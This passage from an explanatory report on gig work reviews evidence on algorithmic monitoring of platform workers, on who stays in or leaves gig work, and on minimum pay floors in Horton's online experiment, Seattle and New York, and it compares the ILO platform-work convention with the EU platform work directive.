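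Skills that are useful elsewhere can also go unrewarded if clients don't know about them. A freelancer who learns from a chatbot has no certificate or known teacher to point to. Imteyaz and Rajpal call these skills "invisible competencies". Some freelancers took formal courses mainly for the certificate, even when AI could have taught them much the same material. These courses are costly, but the certificates reassure clients.

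Other freelancers can be good teachers. One interviewee won a job involving state employment rules after a colleague in human resources explained them to her. But freelancers also compete with the people they help. Another interviewee said he would usually share what he knew with a competitor only in exchange for something useful, and would describe his general method but not hand over finished work.

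### How common automated control is

Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) gives the broadest figures on how many online workers face this kind of management. Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions, surveyed online workers with the European Labour Authority and received almost 4,000 responses in 15 member states. Software tracked the time of 78 percent of respondents, the messages of 67 percent, and the screens or keystrokes of 53 percent. Roughly two-thirds were compared with other workers on leaderboards, and about three-quarters had points or ratings.

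Eurofound classed 43 percent of workers as under "comprehensive control", meaning they were heavily monitored and ranked, had limited choice of tasks, and faced penalties for poor performance. Only 14 percent worked much as traditional freelancers do. Even among software developers, a highly skilled group, more than half were under comprehensive control and just 10 percent worked much as freelancers do.

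Older workers reported less control:

| Reported by workers | Younger workers | Aged 50 to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Time tracking | 80% | 68% |
| Screen monitoring | 57% | 38% |
| Leaderboards | 70% | 49% |
| Points or ratings | 76% | 58% |

Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to get onto less controlling platforms. If so, experience has a benefit that pay records would not show. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether anyone made that move. Older workers who disliked monitoring may instead have quit, leaving those who never faced much of it.

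The survey shows that rankings and monitoring are common in online work, but it does not measure their effect on pay or skill. It also leaves out couriers and drivers, and workers can report only the control they notice. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) reports interviews with 16 Indian gig workers, who believed that human teams controlled the rules behind their orders and pay, even though software managed much of the work.

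### Workers who get what they came for

Some people do not want a career from gig work. Duggan and colleagues interviewed couriers who wanted to work three or four hours when it suited them and did not expect training or promotion. One courier with two years' experience said he had good days and miserable ones, but doubted an office job would make him happier. Judging the app by whether it leads to a better job would miss what he values about it.

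For others, flexible work may be the only paid work they can do. One woman in the Upwork panel had a master's degree in education but was not certified to teach in Illinois, where she had moved for her husband's job, so she wrote educational material for clients elsewhere. Another cared for her father-in-law and an adult child, and expected to freelance for the rest of her working life. If she earned $10,000 a year on Upwork and could not take an outside job, the site would have raised her income by $10,000. Comparing her with an office worker earning $40,000 would instead show a loss of $30,000.

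Only 6 percent of women and 7 percent of men in the panel named flexibility as their main reason for starting freelance work. But a third of the women named family responsibilities, and their interviews show that flexible hours let them combine work and family. Kim and colleagues found that men valued flexibility as well, though they talked more about arranging work around their own preferences.

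App work can also end a long period without income. An American driver whose industry had collapsed started again by renting a car through Lyft, and said the work gave him "something to live for". In an Indian survey that Kumar and Narayanan cite, about 32 percent of food-delivery workers had been unemployed for about five months before they joined. The platforms gave these people work, even if many would have preferred a different job.

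Students can choose gig work to support their studies even if they learn little from it. JFF (2023), an American organisation concerned with education and work, interviewed low-income gig workers aged 18 to 26 in a dozen cities. Most were students or recent graduates, and most did low-skilled work that did not advance their careers. But the money came quickly and the hours fitted around classes. If a student delivers meals to pay for a nursing course, the course raises her later pay, and the gig work helps her finish it. She might have finished sooner with a grant, but grants are not always available.

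Freelancing can also lead to running a business. One man in the Upwork panel combined freelancing with a legal job for seven years before going full-time. When his work dried up in 2023, he began turning his one-man business into an agency, partly out of ambition and partly because freelancing no longer paid enough. The tax evidence that gig workers often start firms in related industries suggests that he is not unusual.

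The same job can affect workers quite differently. *I Too Have Career Aspirations* (2025), a qualitative study of food-delivery riders, describes riders both acting and failing to act on their career plans. The British group Doteveryone argues that gig work gives freedom to people with skills and money but traps those without them. That is plausible, but its researchers set out to hear from trapped workers, so they could not compare the two groups fairly.

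Some of the differences between gig workers' careers predate their gig work. *Becoming a gig worker* (2025) identifies six career paths into gig work in Britain and suggests that people's earlier careers limit which kind of gig work they can do. A consultant who freelances happily and a courier who feels stuck may have had very different prospects to begin with, so their later success is weak evidence of how either platform affected them.

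### The people who left

Interviews with current workers tend to make gig work look more permanent than it is for most people who try it. Suppose 100 people join an app every month. Ninety leave after two months, as they had planned, and ten stay for three years. After a few years, the app has 180 short-term workers and 360 long-term ones at any time. About two-thirds of a random sample of current workers will therefore be long-term, although nine in ten people who join leave after two months.

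Duggan and colleagues interviewed only people who had been active for at least three months, which would exclude all the short-term workers in this example. They also recruited many interviewees by approaching couriers in the street, where someone who works 40 hours a week is easier to meet than someone who works five. Thirty-four of the 56 interviewees worked full time, whereas most platform workers in American tax records also had an ordinary job. The interviews are therefore more representative of people who depend on the apps than of the average platform worker.

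Interviews that miss workers who have already left could be biased in either direction. They exaggerate how hard it is to leave gig work if most of those workers left for better jobs, but they understate the harm if many left because the platform closed their accounts or because they could not afford to keep driving.

Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping in touch with freelancers who had stopped taking jobs. But only 21 people gave interviews in all five rounds, and those who found demanding work elsewhere may have been the first to drop out. The study's $1,000 earnings minimum also excluded people who had tried Upwork and earned little or nothing, which was the usual result for applicants in Stanton and Thomas's freelance records.

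*Just a Gig?* (2020) uses repeated interviews with 11 gig workers to examine what distinguishes those who leave gig work from those who stay. The interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but the sample is too small to show whether savings, education or a better first rating made the difference.

A stronger study would start with everyone who joined a platform in the same month and contact them two years later, whether or not they were still active. It would ask those who had left what work they do now, how they found it and whether the new employer cared about their gig record. The platforms have the names needed for this, but a tax agency could run a similar study without their help by surveying people who first received platform income in a given year.

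## Tests of pay floors, and the new rules on automated management

Higher pay would be the quickest improvement for people who stay on a platform because other work is hard to find. Some governments now set a pay floor, a minimum rate per hour or task, and new rules also cover the software that manages the work. A floor raises a worker's earnings from each job, but buyers may respond by ordering less or choosing different workers. Beginners seem to lose most when buyers choose whom to hire, while established workers seem to lose most when an app offers the work to anyone who signs up.

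### A minimum wage assigned at random

*Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton 2017) tested minimum wages on a large site where employers hire people by the hour for online work such as data entry and programming. The site randomly divided 159,656 job openings into four groups. About three-quarters of the openings had no minimum, and the rest had a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. If an applicant bid below the minimum, the site told them to raise the bid, but not by how much. Neither employers nor workers knew about the experiment, so workers could not seek out the jobs with a minimum.

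The minimum mattered most in administrative jobs, where median pay without one was close to $4 an hour:

| Minimum wage | Hourly pay of those hired | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | About 15% higher | More than 15% lower |
| $3 | About 25% higher | 20 to 25% lower |
| $4 | Nearly 40% higher | About 20% lower |

The $4 minimum made employers only slightly less likely to hire. Across all openings, the chance of a hire fell by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 35 percent. Among jobs that a statistical model predicted would pay less than $5 an hour, it fell by about 4 points, from a base of 38 percent.

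In those low-paid jobs, each extra dollar in the minimum raised hourly pay by about 10 percent, cut hours by about 7 percent and reduced the chance of a hire by about 1 percentage point. These changes almost cancel out (1.10 × 0.93 × 0.976 ≈ 1), so as a rough estimate, workers as a group earned the same amount per advertised job as before, for fewer hours of work.

But they were not the same workers. Employers facing a minimum hired people with higher past earnings, higher past wages and higher advertised rates, and Horton estimates that this shift explains about half of the fall in hours. In his model, an employer with a project of size Y compares applicants by total cost,

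cost = w × Y/y,

where w is the hourly rate an applicant asks for and y is how much they finish in an hour. Suppose a shop needs 200 product descriptions entered. A beginner who enters ten an hour for $2 costs $40, and an experienced worker who enters 20 an hour for $5 costs $50, so the shop hires the beginner. With a $3 minimum, the beginner costs $60 and the shop hires the experienced worker. Average hourly pay rises from $2 to $5 and hours fall by half, although nobody has received a raise.

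### Why a floor can close the first rung

A low price is one of the few advantages a newcomer can offer. Ahmed and colleagues found that a discount could make up for having no work record, and Pallais found that a first job and a detailed review led to more work. A floor that rules out the discount may therefore deprive a beginner of later work as well as a first job. Established freelancers gain because they no longer compete with people charging $2 an hour. Those who already have a record when the floor takes effect benefit most, since they got their first reviews when they could still charge less.

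Horton's results support this argument but do not prove it. He compared workers by signs of productivity, such as past wages, and someone with a low past wage may have been on the site for years. The floor would not affect a skilled newcomer who asks for $20 an hour. To show that the floor blocks careers, a study would have to follow new workers and check whether those who missed out on a first job ever got one later.

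After the experiment, the site imposed a minimum wage on all hourly jobs. Workers who had been earning less than the new minimum raised their bids, and their chance of getting hired fell substantially. They did not leave the site or apply less often, so many presumably put the same effort into applying and got less work. Employers filled as large a share of their openings as before, but Horton's published version (2025) reports that they posted far fewer jobs of the kind the minimum would have affected. That fits Stanton and Thomas's simulations, in which the largest losses came from jobs that employers never posted.

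Hours may fall less where the employer needs someone for a fixed time, such as four hours at a shop till, however quickly that person works. *Just After Minimum Wage Hikes* (2025) examines a Japanese platform for "spot work", where people take single shifts. After the minimum wage rose in Tokyo, jobs paying less than the new rate either disappeared or moved up to it, while the length of shifts hardly changed.

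### Seattle's floor on each delivery

Since 13 January 2024, delivery apps in Seattle have had to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that is more. A 20-minute, 4-mile delivery must therefore pay at least $11.76 before tips. Paid time starts when a courier accepts an offer, so couriers still earn nothing while waiting for one.

An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied the law with records from Gridwise, whose app covers about a tenth of platform drivers in Washington State. The records include most of the large delivery apps, so drivers who switched between them stayed in the data. The economists compared people who had been delivering in Seattle with those who had been delivering elsewhere in the state, over roughly six months on each side of the change. Their main results are for drivers who had been making more than about 20 deliveries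 a month.

| Busier Seattle drivers | Average before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | $4.09 higher |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | $1.51 lower |
| Bonuses and adjustments per delivery | $0.33 | $0.92 higher |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | $3.56 higher |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | 26% fewer among those still delivering |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | No lasting change |

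At these averages, 100 deliveries before the law brought in $1,037, and 74 deliveries afterwards brought in $1,031. Earnings rose in the first month, when pay per delivery had gone up but the number of deliveries had not yet fallen. From the second month, the drop in deliveries offset the higher pay per delivery.

The effect on each delivery inside the city was larger than the table shows. Average base pay per delivery there rose from $5.37 to $12.52, but Seattle drivers made about half their deliveries in the surrounding county, where the law did not apply.

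The apps passed on much of the cost of the pay floor to customers. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and the number of deliveries in the city fell. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped customers from tipping at checkout, and tips fell most on those two apps.

Drivers do not seem to have worked fewer hours, although the estimates are imprecise. They completed 0.3 to 0.4 fewer deliveries per hour. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the two apps with detailed enough records, they waited about five minutes longer between deliveries and travelled about a quarter of a mile farther to the next pick-up.

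### Established drivers and newcomers

Established drivers accounted for the fall in Seattle's deliveries. Deliveries by drivers who joined after the law took effect changed in almost the same way in Seattle as in the rest of the state. Within three months, these newcomers were making more than half of the city's deliveries, while elsewhere established drivers were still making about twice as many as newcomers.

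This is the reverse of what happened in Horton's experiment, probably because the two platforms distribute work differently. An employer who has to pay at least $4 an hour can read the applications and choose the best person. A customer ordering dinner does not choose the courier, and the app offers the order to someone nearby. Seattle's law raised the pay for each delivery but did not give any courier priority for new orders. Experienced couriers may know the city better or have a higher tier, but they still lost about a quarter of their deliveries.

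An and colleagues explain the result with a model in which hourly earnings equal pay per delivery times deliveries per hour. Suppose couriers earn $20 an hour from two $10 deliveries, about what they could earn elsewhere. If a law raises pay to $13.50 a delivery, they earn $27 an hour at first. More people then sign up, until each courier makes only about one and a half deliveries an hour and earns $20 again. In this model, a floor on pay per delivery raises hourly earnings only if something limits entry and customers do not cut their orders too sharply.

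The evidence that newcomers crowded the market is suggestive. Their share of Seattle's deliveries grew because established drivers made fewer, while newcomers' deliveries did not grow faster than in the rest of the state. Established drivers also moved more of their work out of the city, which would raise the newcomers' share even if no additional drivers had joined. But one would expect newcomers to make fewer deliveries too in a shrinking market, and they did not. An and colleagues accept that a sharp fall in customer demand could also explain why earnings did not rise.

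Drivers who had made only a few deliveries a month may have gained a little. Their pay per delivery rose by about as much, and their number of deliveries did not clearly fall. The estimated gain is about 30 percent, but they had been earning only about $62 a month, so it is less than $20 a month and could be due to chance. Most had also stopped delivering by then.

### Arguments over the Seattle result

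Critics of the law treat the study as proof that it failed. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, cites it alongside company figures from the first weeks, including a loss of 30,000 orders at DoorDash and a 30 percent drop at Uber Eats, and repeats reports that drivers were earning less than half their previous earnings. The study contradicts those reports, at least for the average busy driver, whose earnings rose in the first month and then returned to their earlier level. The economists' own article for a general audience, *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired* (Garin, Kovak and An, 2026), also has a headline that overstates the finding, since they found neither a lasting gain nor a loss in earnings.

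Supporters had hoped for much more. Working Washington's *New report finds Seattle gig workers average just $9.58/hour in net pay* (2022) estimated that raising pay to the minimum wage after expenses would give workers another $79 million. The study by An and colleagues shows no sign of a gain on that scale for busy drivers, but it does offer supporters some arguments. Drivers' total base pay rose even though they made fewer deliveries, and they would have come out ahead if tips had not fallen. An and colleagues also raise the possibility that some apps removed tipping at checkout partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, tips might recover once the companies accepted the law as permanent, and six months of data would be too short to show it.

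Drivers may also have saved on fuel, because they earned the same money from fewer deliveries. If a delivery covers 4 miles and the next pick-up is 1 mile away, 100 deliveries take 500 miles. After the law, 74 deliveries with pick-ups 0.3 miles farther apart would take about 392. An and colleagues found no evidence that drivers' costs fell, but they measured the straight-line distance between jobs on two apps, not total mileage. Drivers who circled in search of orders would have saved less than this estimate.

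### New York and the number of drivers

New York City introduced a minimum pay standard for ride-hailing drivers in 2019. An and colleagues cite a study by Koustas, Parrott and Reich, who estimated that passengers took 0.68 percent fewer trips for each 1 percent increase in price. At that rate, a 10 percent fare increase would reduce trips by 6.8 percent but raise passengers' total spending by about 2.5 percent, so drivers as a group could earn more.

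The gain per driver depends on how many drivers share the money, and would disappear if their number grew by 2.5 percent. The estimate of passenger demand does not show how New York's drivers fared, or whether experienced drivers did better than new ones. It also applies to ride-hailing and may not hold for meal delivery, because diners may find it easier to collect their own meals than passengers do to walk home.

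A city could make a pay floor work better by limiting the number of drivers, as many cities have long done with taxis. But An and colleagues point out that people could then no longer start work whenever they needed money. Being able to start right away is the main benefit of platform work for a laid-off worker who uses an app to get through a few months without wages. A limit would protect the earnings of current drivers and make new drivers wait.

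### The ILO convention and the EU directive

Two recent sets of rules deal more directly with automated sorting and algorithmic management. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) and 38 according to the law firm Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The European Union adopted Directive 2024/2831 in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

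| Subject | ILO Convention 193 | EU Directive 2024/2831 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Platforms must tell workers, before they start, how automated systems affect their work | Platforms must tell workers about systems that monitor them or make decisions |
| Decisions that harm a worker | Written explanation on request | Right to contest decisions that affect working conditions |
| Human review | For withheld pay, suspension, deactivation and termination | For significant decisions |
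| Employment status | Countries must classify workers mainly by the facts of their work | The law presumes employment where a platform directs and controls the work |
| Personal data | Workers can see, correct and delete it | Workers can also transfer it, including ratings and reviews |

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would help a courier whose account an app has closed more than one whose ranking has fallen. Under Article 15, both could ask for a written explanation if the decision significantly harmed their access to work, but the right to a review covers only unpaid money and the loss of an account or contract. A DoorDash courier who dropped from Platinum to Silver could learn why, but would have no right under the convention to a review.

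The treaty is also vague about what a review involves. Countries must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement", which could mean a trained employee who can overturn the decision or someone who approves the software's answer in a few seconds. Another article requires countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A company might cite that article to avoid explaining how its score works, although it could still tell a courier which deliveries had lowered their score.

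The EU directive goes further than the convention on employment status. The convention requires countries to look at how the work is actually done, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* criticises the convention for leaving much to national interpretation. *Zero for 27* (2026), a post in the newsletter Thoughts of a European, explains that the directive shifts the burden of proof, so a platform has to prove that a worker is self-employed if the facts show that it directs and controls the work. The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

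The two texts differ most on whether workers can take their reputation with them. Article 16 of the convention lets workers see their data and have it corrected or erased, but gives them no right to transfer it. Article 9 of the directive gives workers a right to transfer the data from their work, including ratings and reviews, and to have the platform send it directly to someone else. The courier in earlier examples lacked this kind of record when applying to another app or a restaurant.

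### Where the rules apply

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect twelve months after two of them register their ratifications, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. Several countries with many platform workers did not support it. According to the website Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and fourteen others abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

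Haász reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December deadline for the EU directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving some platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only three countries the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania. They write that France was still drafting its law and that late countries risk fines.

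Germany had no draft law a month before the deadline, and the chamber that represents its states was asking the government for one. A presumption of employment may also not solve a problem in German food delivery, where some riders already count as employees of subcontractors rather than of the platform whose app directs them. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, argue for a ban on subcontracting, so that the company running the software would also have to be the employer.

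The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU do platform work. For most of them, the new rights depend on laws their governments have yet to pass.

### What the rules could change in a career

Both sets of rules could reduce the harm from wrongful deactivation, which some workers reported in Human Rights Watch's Texas survey. A quick review by a person would help full-time workers most, since they may lose their tier as well as their income while they wait for a decision.

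The right to transfer ratings could give workers better alternatives to their current app, but only if other employers or apps value those ratings. The directive does not require a restaurant or a rival app to look at a courier's record, and nobody has tested whether conventional employers would. Average scores are often so high that they barely distinguish one worker from another, so a verified history of 3,000 punctual deliveries might impress an employer more than a 4.9-star rating.

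Employment status could change careers more, because employees usually have a right to the minimum wage. If that wage covers waiting time, a platform has a reason to limit how many people work at once. Suppose 20 couriers are available when 12 would be enough. The extra eight cost the platform nothing if they are contractors paid by the delivery, but €112 an hour if they are employees on €14 an hour. The platform would probably schedule fewer people. Those with shifts would have steadier hours and less unpaid waiting, but newcomers might find no shifts available.

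Under Article 7 of the convention, countries should "encourage career and skills development" in their national policies, according to their circumstances, but platforms have no duty to provide training. The directive's rules on status, information and review do not create one either. A minimum wage could in theory give a platform a reason to pay for training, but the studies that Acemoglu and Pischke cite found no increase in training.

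The rules also do little to make workers harder to replace. A platform that explains its decisions can still use software to make beginners nearly as productive as experienced workers, and a client can still replace a freelancer with an AI agent. No article requires pay to rise with length of service or creates a better job to move into. Knowing why a score fell may help a courier raise it, but that skill is mostly specific to the platform.

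Many ordinary employees are managed by similar software but do not gain these rights. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* reports the results of an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers. In the United States, 90 percent of them worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, as did 79 percent in the European countries surveyed. A courier who leaves an app for a warehouse job may therefore still have work assigned by software, but with fewer rights to an explanation.

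Researchers could measure the effects of Europe's rules by comparing the four countries that met the deadline with similar countries that missed it. They could track couriers' hours, pay and moves into other jobs before and after the laws took effect. The evidence would be weaker than Horton's experiment, because the countries that acted early may differ in other ways. Data on the platforms' rankings would strengthen it, because researchers could then check whether workers who take a good record with them when they move get better jobs than those who leave one behind.
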